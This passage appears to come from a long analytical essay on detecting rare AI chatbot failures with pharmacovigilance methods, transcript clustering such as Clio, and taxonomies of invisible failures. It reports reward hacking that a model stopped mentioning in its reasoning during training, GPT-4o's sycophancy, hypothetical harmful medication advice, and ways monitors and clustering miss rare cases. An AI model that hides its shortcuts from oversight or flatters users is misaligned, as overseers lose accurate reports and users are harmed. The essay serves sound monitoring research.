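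The two findings are compatible, because a method can produce more good hits without producing any of them sooner. *How to interact with medical terminologies* reports a similar result for OntoADR, a system that groups MedDRA terms by their formal definitions. Grouping increased the number of signals but didn't necessarily detect them earlier. The paper suggests that the groups may have contained too many terms.

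The European Medicines Agency advises companies and regulators to screen preferred terms, citing a 2012 paper by Hill and colleagues on grouping related terms. Preferred terms are the second-finest level of MedDRA, so they already merge the most specific wordings. The agency also lets analysts combine preferred terms that are effectively synonyms, meaning that a person reporting a single case might not be able to choose between them without a specialist's evaluation. "Insomnia" and "Initial insomnia" would probably qualify.

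Any test that uses known harms is limited to harms someone has already noticed. If analysts were mostly looking at preferred terms, they would mostly have noticed harms that show up there. A side effect scattered over fifteen terms might still be unknown, in which case it could not have been in PROTECT's test set. PROTECT's result is therefore good evidence that grouping does little for the kind of harm regulators usually find, but weaker evidence about the kind they miss.

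### When other choices matter more

PROTECT also tested dividing the reports by patient characteristics, such as age or region, rather than by event. Running the calculation separately within each group gave substantial benefits over a single calculation for everyone. Calculating within each group and then combining the results into one adjusted figure, which statisticians call stratification, did not. The researchers hadn't expected this. A plausible reason is that averaging across groups hides a harm that mainly affects one of them, such as children, just as the overall AUC hid the results for patients without drains. The European Medicines Agency cautions that small databases may not benefit from dividing reports this way, and recognises in its guidance that subgroups can contain too few cases to analyse.

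When PROTECT's researchers compared detection methods across several databases, the choice of threshold affected performance much more than the choice of statistic. They also studied masking, where one heavily reported drug raises the background rate of an event so much that the event no longer stands out for other drugs. Masking rarely changed whether a drug-event pair qualified for review, but when it did, the event was usually one that people seldom reported. A team tracking a rare AI failure therefore has reason to check whether one huge cluster is inflating its baseline.

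In another test, the researchers searched British general-practice records for about 500 known drug-safety signals and found none of them earlier than the European Medicines Agency had. In many cases the records didn't reliably show who was taking the drug, so no grouping of the diagnoses would have helped.

### The FDA's custom groups

The FDA has gone further than the Europeans in grouping side effects, though for a different kind of data. Its reviewers examine clinical trials before a drug reaches the market, when a side effect may have affected only a few participants. Proestel and colleagues describe 104 custom groups that the agency built for these reviews.

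MedDRA's own hierarchy was a poor basis for grouping related terms. To collect the terms for abdominal pain, a reviewer would need at least two high level terms, because "Abdominal discomfort" sits in a different one from "Abdominal pain". The one containing "Abdominal discomfort" also contains hiccups and bad breath, so a reviewer who included it to avoid missing relevant events would also bring in unrelated ones.

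So the reviewers made their own lists. They used software to find the most common side effects on more than 38,000 drug labels, asked the agency's divisions what else they needed, and drew candidate terms from more than 5,000 trials. More than 80 reviewers took part. Each list has a narrow version, whose terms make the condition very likely, and a broad version, whose terms only suggest it. For depression, "Major depression" is a narrow term, while "Crying" and "Suicidal ideation" are broad ones. A reviewer who finds a difference between the drug and the control group looks at the individual terms to see whether a few account for the difference or many were each reported slightly more often.

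The FDA's groups also include events that seem to have another cause. The standard query for acute pancreatitis leaves out alcoholic pancreatitis, on the assumption that the drug didn't cause it. The FDA's version includes it, partly because a doctor who knows that a patient drinks may blame alcohol for something the drug did. In the medication example, the user whose short-story hero takes the same pills is a similar case. A taxonomy that excluded fiction would leave out that conversation, whatever the chatbot advised.

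The FDA used 459 late-stage trials to check the groups. For each group, the reviewers asked whether the event was more common among people who took a drug already known to cause it than among people in the control arms. It was for 93% of the narrow groups, 94% of the broad groups, and three of the four algorithmic groups, which combine terms with information such as laboratory results.

This test was easy to pass because any excess at all counted as success. A meaningless group would pass about half the time. The test also did not compare the groups with individual terms, which Proestel and colleagues list as possible future work. They say that the groups have improved the agency's ability to detect signals, but they base that judgement on the reviewers' experience with them.

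A group of terms that suits one job may not suit another. The standard query for acute kidney failure has 19 preferred terms in its narrow version and 51 in its broad one, because analysts don't want to miss a case that someone recorded only as dialysis. For the leaflets that doctors read, Große-Michaelis and colleagues propose a group of just two near-synonyms, and they say such groups aren't meant for detecting new harms. In its slides, CIOMS (2025), the international council that convened their working group, likewise distinguishes precise coding from clear communication.

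Building groups by hand takes a lot of expert time, and software can now do some of the work. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) describes a system that collects the terms whose meanings are close enough to a query. Its developers recommend starting with a similarity threshold of 0.60 and raising it to get a narrower group, so the user controls granularity with a single number. *SHIELD* (2026), a related project on clinical trials, reviews several such systems.

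Analysts can also keep terms separate but use evidence about related terms when assessing each one. If reports of "Insomnia" and "Initial insomnia" both rise a little with a new drug, each rise makes the other more credible. PROTECT's researchers found that statistical models of this kind can improve detection in trial data, though they need more computation. *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* applies this idea based on how similar the terms are in meaning.

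### From patients to transcripts

The X-ray results carry over to AI transcripts fairly directly, because an average can hide failures in a small group whatever it summarizes. A chatbot could give good answers to 99% of health questions and bad ones to most people who ask about stopping a drug. But each X-ray came with a label, so the radiologist knew which ones the model had got wrong. That made it possible to read only the mistakes and to compare error rates between clusters. A company has no such labels for its 100,000 weekly conversations and has, at best, a detector that is often wrong.

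Failures are also easier to detect in drug reports than in transcripts because people file a drug report only after they suspect a harm, so the database consists of possible side effects. Most chatbot conversations contain no failure, and users may not complain about the ones that do. Disproportionality can be useful once a team has flags or complaints to count, but the team needs another way to collect them.

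The drug-safety findings also depend on MedDRA, a dictionary that its publishers update every March and September. Its term "Insomnia" means roughly the same thing from one year to the next. However, *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, a review of earlier research, found important differences between coders and concluded that MedDRA's specificity had made detection much harder. Even so, a regulator can compare this year's insomnia reports with last year's. AI developers have no agreed list of terms for what their models do wrong, and a labelling model may give the same behaviour a new title each time it runs.

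Models also change faster than drugs. A tablet has the same ingredients for years, so reports have time to accumulate. The studies behind the European Medicines Agency's guidance looked at monthly summaries. OpenAI started to withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after the rollout finished, so a monthly count could have mixed that version's conversations with those of the versions before and after it.

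The European and American approaches would produce different taxonomies for the forty conversations. The European test for synonyms would keep "told user to stop blood-pressure tablets" and "told user to stop antidepressants" separate, since anyone reporting a case could tell them apart. An FDA reviewer would be more likely to put both in a group such as "Advice to stop prescribed medicine". If the failure were spread over ten classes of drug, the American approach would work much better, regardless of PROTECT's average result.

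Either approach needs a record of what the chatbot advised. Alecu and colleagues faced a similar requirement when they tried to group 55 WHO-ART terms for bleeding, such as "Haematoma", by computer. They used SNOMED CT, a larger medical terminology that records how conditions relate to one another. A search by type of condition found none of the 55 terms, because SNOMED CT had no suitable parent category. A search by type of damage found 46, because SNOMED CT's editors had recorded the damage for most of the conditions. If a summary mentions only the user's question about dizziness, a computer can't group it by what the chatbot advised.

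## The unit and the feature by which outputs are sorted

How easily a team can find the forty medication conversations depends on the feature it sorts by. Suppose it sorts the same 100,000 conversations in four ways. Two use what the user brought to the conversation, either the topic they raised or the task they wanted done. The other two use the model's conduct, either whether it did what the user asked or what it encouraged the user to do. The table gives invented numbers for each, using the earlier detector, which flags every true case and 5% of harmless conversations. As before, z compares a category's extra flags with chance variation.

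| Sorted by | Where the forty cases land | Highest z |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 12 among 1,600 conversations about heart and blood pressure, 11 among 3,600 about mental health, 8 among 2,500 about diet, 5 among 4,900 about household money, 3 among 900 about sleep, 1 among 8,100 about fiction | 1.3 |
| Task | 17 among 22,500 factual questions, 14 among 6,400 requests for personal advice, 8 among 4,900 requests for a plan, 1 among 8,100 requests for a story | 0.8 |
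| Conduct: did the model comply? | 40 among 90,000 in which it did | 0.6 |
| Conduct: what did the model encourage? | 40 among 400 in which it encouraged a risky health decision | 8.7 |

Even a team that checks only ten categories needs a z of about 2.6, so sorting by topic or task wouldn't reveal the failure. Smaller categories wouldn't help. If the team split the heart and blood-pressure conversations by drug into sixteen leaves of 100, each leaf would contain fewer than one case on average. Fifty random transcripts from the unsplit category would include at least one case only about a third of the time. Fifty from the "risky health decision" category would do so over 99% of the time, and most reviewers would open that category because of its title alone.

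The third row shows that sorting by conduct doesn't guarantee that a failure gets noticed. "Refused", "partly complied" and "complied" are sensible headings for a team worried about misuse. But under these headings all forty cases fall in the largest category, because the chatbot was being as helpful as it could.

The fourth row makes sorting by conduct look better than it would in practice, because its category fits the failure so well. A team that had not anticipated the failure could still ask an open question, such as "what did the assistant encourage the user to do?", and cluster the answers, as tools like Clio allow. But a model can usually identify the topic from the user's first message, whereas to describe conduct it has to read and judge the assistant's replies. If the labelling model judged two weeks without tablets harmless, it might write "supports the user's choice".

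Other failures show up only when outputs are sorted by other features. If a chatbot gives worse answers in Vietnamese than in English, the team has to sort by language to see it. Nobody knows beforehand which feature an unknown failure will correlate with, so it makes sense to sort by several. With the Bonferroni correction, going from one set of 1,000 categories to three raises the cut-off for z only slightly, from about 3.9 to 4.15. The bigger drawback is probably the time reviewers spend looking through three sets of titles.

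### Conversations, steps, runs and accounts

The team also has to choose a unit, the thing it sorts and counts. Suppose each of the 100,000 conversations contains ten chatbot replies, and each of the forty bad conversations contains one bad reply. If the team sorts replies instead of conversations, the failure rate drops from one in 2,500 conversations to one in 25,000 replies. With the same topics and false-flag rate, each category has ten times as many items but no more true cases, so z falls by a factor of about 3.2.

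On the other hand, a single reply is about fewer things than a whole conversation. A reply that suggests a break from the tablets may read much the same in a conversation about dizziness as in one about a household budget, so an algorithm is more likely to group the two together. A smaller unit makes the failure rarer overall but may also put its cases in the same group.

Taxi, the system Dar describes, uses a small unit. It divides each agent's run into steps (messages, tool calls and tool results) and clusters the steps. This can reveal, for example, an unnecessary step that agents repeat across thousands of runs. A summary of each run would probably leave that step out, because the agent may recover and finish the task, even though the company still pays for the extra work.

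Step clusters are much worse at revealing something an agent failed to do. Suppose an agent should back up a database before it deletes old records, but it skips the backup. Every step it took belongs in an ordinary cluster, and the missing step isn't in any cluster. Dar partly addresses this by treating a run as a sequence of cluster names, so an analyst can map which clusters usually follow which and look for unusual sequences. A team can also write checks that cover a whole run, such as one that fails when an agent skips a required tool. But Dar presents these checks as a way to catch the return of a bug that the team already understands.

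Dar lists other limits. Agents' steps often contain long blocks of code, which can influence the clustering even when they are irrelevant to the behaviour of interest. New steps go into existing clusters until someone publishes a new version of the taxonomy, so old categories can impose what Dar calls a "stale lens" on new behaviour. Taxi also doesn't yet handle multi-agent systems, where the failure may lie in what one agent told another. Dar calls a taxonomy "one lens" on the data and recommends using it alongside direct searches of the text.

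Some failures are visible only across several conversations. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations made GPT-4o more sycophantic in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general increase. A chatbot with this memory could talk someone out of taking their medicine over five evenings without giving the full advice on any one evening. A reviewer would have to sort outputs by account to see the failure.

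Sorting by account can also hide failures. One bad conversation is easy to miss in the record of someone who has had 3,000, and the coordinated keyword requests that Tamkin and colleagues found would have been split across accounts. But a count of forty conversations could mean forty people at risk or one novelist who kept asking for new drafts of the same scene.

### Sorting by whether the user noticed

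A company could also sort conversations by how users reacted. It already has complaints and thumbs-down clicks, and it doesn't need a theory of what might go wrong. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimated how many failures this would miss. It used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Potts and Sudhof removed adversarial and explicit conversations and drew 100,000 of the remaining English ones at random. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, then judged whether each one contained a failure.

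A failure is called invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In one transcript, a user asks which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT names Baltimore. When the user asks for numbers, ChatGPT gives 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. The user then asks which city had the most homicides, is told Chicago, and never mentions the contradiction.

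Opus 4.6 tagged 62,557 conversations, or 63%, as failures. Of these, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor relying on complaints, corrections and negative remarks would catch 12% of failures. If it also caught the mixed ones, it would catch 21%.

These figures depend heavily on using the conversation as the unit. In about 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain in a later one. Potts and Sudhof considered this problem and report that about half the failures in longer conversations were still invisible. But if all the visible and mixed failures came from longer conversations, the same figures imply that about 36,000 of the 49,000 invisible failures came from single-message conversations. Some of those users may have been unhappy enough to start a new conversation and ask again. Sorting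 by account instead of by conversation would have made the repeated request look like a complaint.

Potts and Sudhof divide the invisible failures into eight types. The three most common are "the walkaway", where the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation; "the silent mismatch", where the model pursues a plausible goal that isn't the user's; and "the confidence trap", where the user accepts a wrong answer that the model gave with complete confidence. The others are "the drift", "the death spiral", "the contradiction unravel", "the partial recovery" and "the mystery failure", which is a residual category. A conversation can fit more than one type, as the Baltimore conversation did by being both a confidence trap and a contradiction unravel.

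The evidence for these types comes mostly from language models. The two researchers first read transcripts themselves, including 100 that both reviewed, and defined the types from what they found. They then had Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label the same conversations and refine their guidelines where they disagreed. When the models judged whole transcripts, they agreed on 86% of the labels for whether and how a conversation had failed. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.62.

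Agreement improved when the researchers split the work into two stages. First, three models tagged each turn with signals from a list of 63, such as "user expresses frustration". The two annotators then judged each conversation from a short report of those tags, without seeing the transcript. Agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.84. For the eight types, kappa was 0.81 overall but only 0.60 when averaged over the individual labels.

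This is good evidence that two models can apply the same definitions consistently to the same list of tags, but much weaker evidence that the labels are right, because both models would repeat any mistake in the tags. Agreement generally fell when the models also saw the transcript, which suggests that the conversations contained grounds for disagreement that the tags left out.

Similar doubts apply to the residual category, "the mystery failure". It contains only ten transcripts, which Potts and Sudhof take as a sign that the taxonomy has few blind spots. But a model that sees only tags would probably mark a conversation as fine if its failure produced no tags. In an appendix, they report that GPT-5.2 put far more cases in this category when it did the labelling, and they think this is because it tagged too few signals.

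They also tested whether the types would persist in newer models by having four of them, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 itself, answer the user messages from 2,000 single-exchange conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which is almost inevitable when the user never replies. The drop is more informative, although Opus 4.6, the annotator, was partly judging its own answers and is likely to be worse at spotting mistakes by models as capable as itself. The estimate above also implies a failure rate of about 57% for single-message conversations in the main sample, well above the 41.7% here, so Opus 4.6 may not have applied quite the same standard to both samples.

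If the forty medication conversations were among the 100,000, they would probably fall under "the confidence trap", assuming the models recognised the advice as wrong. That category contains more than 7,600 transcripts, so at most one in 190 would be about stopping medicine, and the rest would include many mistakes like the one about Baltimore. The heading describes the model's conduct but not what was at stake.

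Sorting by a second feature would help. A category for confident errors about health would contain most of the forty and far fewer unrelated cases than either heading alone. Opus 4.6 also assigned each conversation to one of 52 subject areas, so the researchers could look at combinations of features. They found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that an answer is wrong. They suggest worrying about the areas with few visible failures.

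### Sorting errors by the skill that failed

The hard part of sorting mistakes in WildChat is knowing which answers were wrong. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, usually come with correct answers, so researchers can focus on sorting the mistakes. Most reports sort them by the type of question, so a model that gets a reasoning question wrong loses points for reasoning even if it reasoned correctly and only made an addition error.

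Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, tried sorting by the cause of the mistake. In their method, ErrorMap, a language model reads the question, the wrong answer and, where available, a reference answer and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires, finds the first major error and writes a short label for the skill that failed. The method then groups these labels into categories, assigns the errors to them, and can repeat the process within each category to make narrower ones.

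The researchers built the ErrorAtlas taxonomy by running ErrorMap on the results of 83 models on 35 datasets. They sampled about a tenth of the failures, 7,049 wrong answers, and ended up with 17 broad categories. The most common was "logical reasoning error", followed by "missing required element", where an answer leaves out something the question asked for. The researchers say that other work has paid little attention to such omissions.

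On MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH and GPQA, three benchmarks known for hard reasoning or knowledge questions, about 44% of the errors were only weakly related to reasoning. Many of these were calculation or counting slips, or missing elements. A developer looking only at the scores might spend months improving a model's reasoning when the model needed a calculator. Dividing the questions more finely, such as by branch of mathematics, wouldn't prevent this misdiagnosis, because any branch can contain both reasoning errors and other kinds.

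The researchers checked their categories in several ways. On MMLU-Pro, ErrorMap's results for GPT-4o were close to those the benchmark's creators had obtained by hand. However, the human reviewers had put 10% of the errors under "other", a category ErrorMap didn't have. ErrorMap may have classified those errors correctly, or it may have forced them into categories where they didn't belong.

In another check, a second model saw an error with two categories, the assigned one and a random alternative, and chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is easy because guessing would score 50% and the random alternative may be clearly wrong, such as "inappropriate refusal" for an arithmetic slip.

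ErrorAtlas covers rare failures less well than these checks suggest. Its published taxonomy leaves out rare and uninformative categories, which is reasonable for a map of common weaknesses. It counts 295 errors, about 4% of the sample, as not covered. But a failure as rare as the medication one, at one in 2,500, would account for about three errors in a sample of this size, probably too few to get their own category. ErrorMap also records only the first major error in each answer, so an answer that begins with a wrong date and then recommends a dangerous dose might count only as a factual error.

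Bad medical advice may not reflect a missing skill. If asked directly, the chatbot might correctly explain why people shouldn't stop taking blood-pressure tablets. If ErrorMap classed the error as a missing warning, the error would fall under "missing required element", along with incomplete forms and half-answered questions.

### A lower count and a worse model

Tracking a narrow category over time creates another problem, because the behaviour can move out of the category without becoming less common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The behaviour was reward hacking, where a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

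*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, quotes figures showing that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone counting the shortcuts it discussed openly would have thought that training was going well. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46.

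Google attributes the change in wording to training pressure on the model's written reasoning. A team that counted hacks by looking at the solutions would have seen the increase regardless of what the model wrote.

### What OpenAI measured before the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025 shows what can happen when a company chooses all its headings beforehand. By its own account, OpenAI had many. One set of tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Other tests measured hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but OpenAI used these mainly to track progress, not to block a release. It also gave the model to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down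 clicks, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

A flattering model could pass all of these. Flattery doesn't make a model worse at coding, and the user who receives it isn't malicious. It may even have improved the model's results in the user tests, since people often like being told that they're right. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and thinks that adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its training signals probably contributed to the problem.

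The unit of testing may also have mattered. OpenAI develops many small changes separately, tests each one and then combines them. It at first thought that several changes had looked beneficial individually but together may have tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI did test the combined model before release, but it used the same categories.

OpenAI had research projects on related behaviours, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but hadn't made them part of its release process. Some of its expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that testers had instructions to focus on tone and style, with no explicit mention of sycophancy. OpenAI's own account doesn't mention such instructions. If the article is right, the testers were also judging outputs under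 headings they had been given.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions. That is a fair objection to treating the episode purely as a failure of categories. OpenAI's remedies addressed both problems. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let staff block a release because of qualitative concerns, even when the quantitative results were good.

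### When complaints do better

A very broad category of users, those unhappy with the product, exposed the sycophancy. After the rollout, OpenAI was watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback.

Scale probably helped the sycophancy get noticed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Suppose one user in 10,000 complains about a flattering chatbot. A trial with 10,000 users would produce one complaint, which a company could easily dismiss, while a release to 500 million would produce 50,000.

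A written complaint also contains more information than a thumbs-down, which only adds one to a count. A user who writes that ChatGPT praised a terrible idea has described the failure without needing a category for it, and if enough users describe the same failure, a team can build a category from their words. A broad feature can therefore work better than a specific one when many people notice the failure easily and dislike it. GPT-4o's flattery met both conditions, since it was so heavy-handed that people made fun of it, but the medication failure may well meet neither.

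## How transcripts are clustered, and what happens to rare cases

If users don't complain about bad medical advice, a safety team has to find it in the transcripts. Anthropic has published most of the details of Clio, the clustering system it introduced in December 2024, including its prompts. Anyone can therefore trace how Clio would process the forty medication conversations and where they would disappear.

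### How Clio works

Clio starts from a random sample. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled whole conversations and sometimes individual replies from Claude. Sampling by reply favours long conversations, and Clio then processes each transcript only up to the sampled reply, so it can miss bad advice that comes later. Analysts can also narrow the sample with a yes-or-no question. In the months before the 2024 US elections, a model checked whether each conversation related to American politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those that did.

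A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, then answers the facet questions, using at most two sentences for the open-ended ones. Its instructions are to be specific about harmful content but to leave out personal details and all proper nouns, which would include the brand names of drugs. The questions used for the paper's clusters were about what the user requested or what task the assistant had to perform. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for extracting the facet, so adding a question about the assistant's conduct would have cost about $45 more at 2024 prices.

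Another model converts each summary into 768 numbers, which act as the coordinates of a point. The k-means algorithm then places k centres among these points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits poorly.

The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because people could use them to work out how much coordinated abuse would fit inside other clusters without forming its own cluster. In giving this reason, Anthropic acknowledges fairly directly that granularity affects what analysts can see with Clio.

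To name a cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random summaries from it and the 50 closest summaries outside it. Claude also builds the hierarchy. It looks at neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges near-duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent and renames the parents to match their contents. Its instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. The target number of categories shrinks by the same factor at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 categories at the top would have a target of about 100 in the middle. Claude can depart from the target, but the target doesn't depend on where the conversations naturally divide.

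Analysts can view the result as a tree or as a map with similar clusters close together, and they can see how fast each cluster is growing.

### Why k-means absorbs small groups

Even if the team did ask about the assistant's conduct, and the forty summaries lie close together, those summaries might not get their own cluster. This is because k-means is designed to minimise the sum of squared distances between points and their cluster centres, and a small group contributes little to that sum.

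Let m rare cases share a cluster with n ordinary ones, and let d be the distance between the middles of the two groups. The cluster's centre is the average of all the points, so it lies dn/(n + m) from the middle of the rare group and dm/(n + m) from the middle of the ordinary group. Compared with giving each group its own centre, sharing one adds

m(dn/(n + m))² + n(dm/(n + m))² = nm/(n + m) × d²

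to the sum. For 40 rare cases among 960 ordinary ones, that is 38.4d².

Because k is fixed, giving the forty their own cluster leaves one fewer for the rest of the data. Suppose the alternative is to cut another group of 1,000 in half. If its points follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ along the group's longest axis, the average of each half lies about 0.8σ from the middle, and the cut saves about 637σ². Giving the forty their own cluster saves more only if 38.4d² exceeds 637σ², so d must be more than about 4σ. Ten cases among 990 would have to be 8σ away, and 160 among 840 would have to be only 2.2σ away.

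A distance of 4σ can be typical when summaries can differ in hundreds of directions. On a single axis, only about one point in 16,000 lies that far from the middle of a normal distribution, but if a group spreads equally along just 16 axes, its typical member does. A rare group could therefore qualify if its summaries have something distinctive in common.

Smaller clusters also make rare cases easier to separate. With an average of 100 conversations per cluster, as in Anthropic's cost estimate, the forty might share a cluster with only 60 others. Separating them would reduce the total squared distance by 24d², while halving another group of 100 would reduce it by 64σ², so a distance of 1.6σ would be enough. This fits the image experiments by Sohoni and colleagues, in which increasing the number of clusters made small subgroups easier to find.

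K-means may not find a separate cluster even when it would lower the total, because the algorithm improves on its starting centres rather than trying every arrangement. If it picks 1,000 starting centres at random from 100,000 conversations, there is about a 67% chance that none of the forty will be among them. A centre can still move towards the forty later, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Algorithms that can leave cases out

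Density-based clustering can leave some points unclustered. HDBSCAN, a widely used algorithm of this kind, measures how close each point is to its neighbours and finds crowded regions surrounded by emptier space. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters. HDBSCAN labels points outside the crowded regions "noise".

If the minimum cluster size is 20 and the forty summaries are tightly packed, they can form a cluster no matter how many ordinary conversations there are elsewhere in the data. If the minimum is 50, they can't, and they end up as noise or as part of a larger cluster. If the forty summaries don't resemble each other or anything else in the data, they will probably all be classed as noise.

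Rare failures could be concentrated in the noise, which is a residual category, but they would be hard to find there. Suppose the algorithm sets aside 20,000 of the 100,000 conversations as noise, including all forty failures. The failure rate in the noise is then one in 500, five times the overall rate. Somebody would still have to read hundreds of unrelated transcripts to find the first case, with no cluster name to suggest what to look for.

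Tamkin and colleagues tried other clustering methods but mostly used k-means, which they found worked surprisingly well. They describe conversations as a continuous range of types without clear gaps, which makes them hard to cluster with an algorithm that looks for gaps. They also tried building the hierarchy with HDBSCAN but preferred Claude's results. These choices are reasonable for mapping how people use a chatbot, where a large number of unclassified conversations would be a nuisance, but a team looking for rare failures might find those conversations the most useful part of the output.

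### How accurate is Clio?

Clio's best-known accuracy figure, 94%, comes from a test on 19,476 artificial chats. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write them in 15 languages on 20 broad topics, such as "financial planning and investment". Clio summarised and clustered the chats without being given the topics. The researchers then supplied the 20 topics as parent categories, and Claude assigned each cluster to one of them. A chat counted as correct if its cluster was assigned to the right topic. Random guessing would score 5%. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

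This is good evidence that Clio can measure how common broad topics are. We learn little from it about rare cases, because each topic had nearly 1,000 chats on average. If forty chats about medicines had contained dangerous advice, Clio could have put them in a larger cluster about side effects, filed that cluster under health, and been marked correct on all forty.

On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think that Claude's evasiveness explains part of the drop, because it worsened both Clio's answers and the artificial chats. Some of the 18 topics also overlapped. In this set too, the topics described what users wanted, so the test didn't measure whether Clio can group conversations by what the assistant did wrong.

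People also checked 200 summaries by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. The model tended to keep the more harmful requests, which helps a team looking for misuse but not one looking for bad answers to innocent questions. In a separate manual check of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster didn't clearly belong there. In a cluster of 1,000, that would be 30 such conversations, almost as many as the 40 cases.

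Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding a single extreme case, may group rare or unusual topics badly, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio has a better chance of finding forty similar cases than one, because forty form a pattern. The size of this advantage depends on the facet and on k, and the accuracy tests didn't vary either of these for rare cases.

### When a small cluster is deleted

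In ordinary runs, Clio deletes clusters below its aggregation threshold because the description of a cluster of three people might identify one of them. A model also removes any cluster whose description contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions.

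An aggregation threshold can hide a rare failure even when the clustering works well. Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50 conversations and the failure occurs in forty. If k-means groups those forty with 960 others, the cluster appears on the analyst's screen but looks ordinary. Clio deletes the cluster if k-means separates them perfectly, because forty is below the minimum. The analyst misses the failure in both cases, and finer clusters would push more groups below the minimum. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures limit detail and may hide some important clusters.

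### What the safety runs found

For safety runs, Anthropic drops both the threshold and the privacy check on cluster descriptions, so even a cluster of five conversations can reach a reviewer. Authorised staff can also trace the results back to individual accounts.

The published discoveries were much bigger than that. Besides the requests for search-engine keywords, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. It also found several accounts reselling access to Claude. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, staff used Clio to look for risks they hadn't anticipated. Most of the activity staff removed during the election run was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

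Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude rate each of 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounted for about half the variation in the other.

The disagreements between Clio and the classifiers were more useful than the correlation. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's rules covered them. They also flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Clio was well suited to finding the translation problem because the facet recorded the user's task, and the missed conversations happened to share one, translation.

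The medication failure doesn't follow those boundaries, and an average rating would probably hide it. If the forty conversations scored 5 and the other 960 in their cluster scored 1, the cluster's average would be 1.16. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters below 1.75 out of the paper's chart of the comparison to make the chart easier to read. With the same scores, a cluster of 1,000 would need 188 bad conversations to appear there.

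A score of 5 may also be optimistic. Claude's ratings agreed well with people's (rank correlation 0.84), but the check used only 200 conversations, and the classifiers had already flagged half of them. The examples in the rating prompt range from a chat about favourite books to explicit threats of violence. None describes an assistant giving bad advice, so Claude might have rated a friendly conversation about blood-pressure tablets as harmless.

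### From internal tool to published research

Since 2024, companies have increasingly used such systems to study how people use AI and shared the results. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google Research, mentions a study that applied Clio to more than four million conversations to find which economic tasks people do with Claude. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic opened its tool to outside researchers. In November 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* described how Google used Urania to study what people ask its Nano Banana image generator to make.

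Wider access makes privacy more important, and researchers now doubt that thresholds are enough to protect it. *SHIP*, another Google paper, cites *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) as evidence that Clio is vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct private information. Kairouz also worked on Urania and SHIP, Google's proposed alternatives to Clio, so the critics and competitors overlap, though this doesn't make the attack less real.

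Google's alternatives use differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. Imagine running the same analysis twice, once with a particular conversation in the data and once without it. The analysis includes some randomness, so each possible result has a probability. Differential privacy requires that

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ,

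and the same with the two datasets swapped. With ε = 1, one conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy and requires more noise. People call ε the privacy budget because each additional question about the data uses some of it up.

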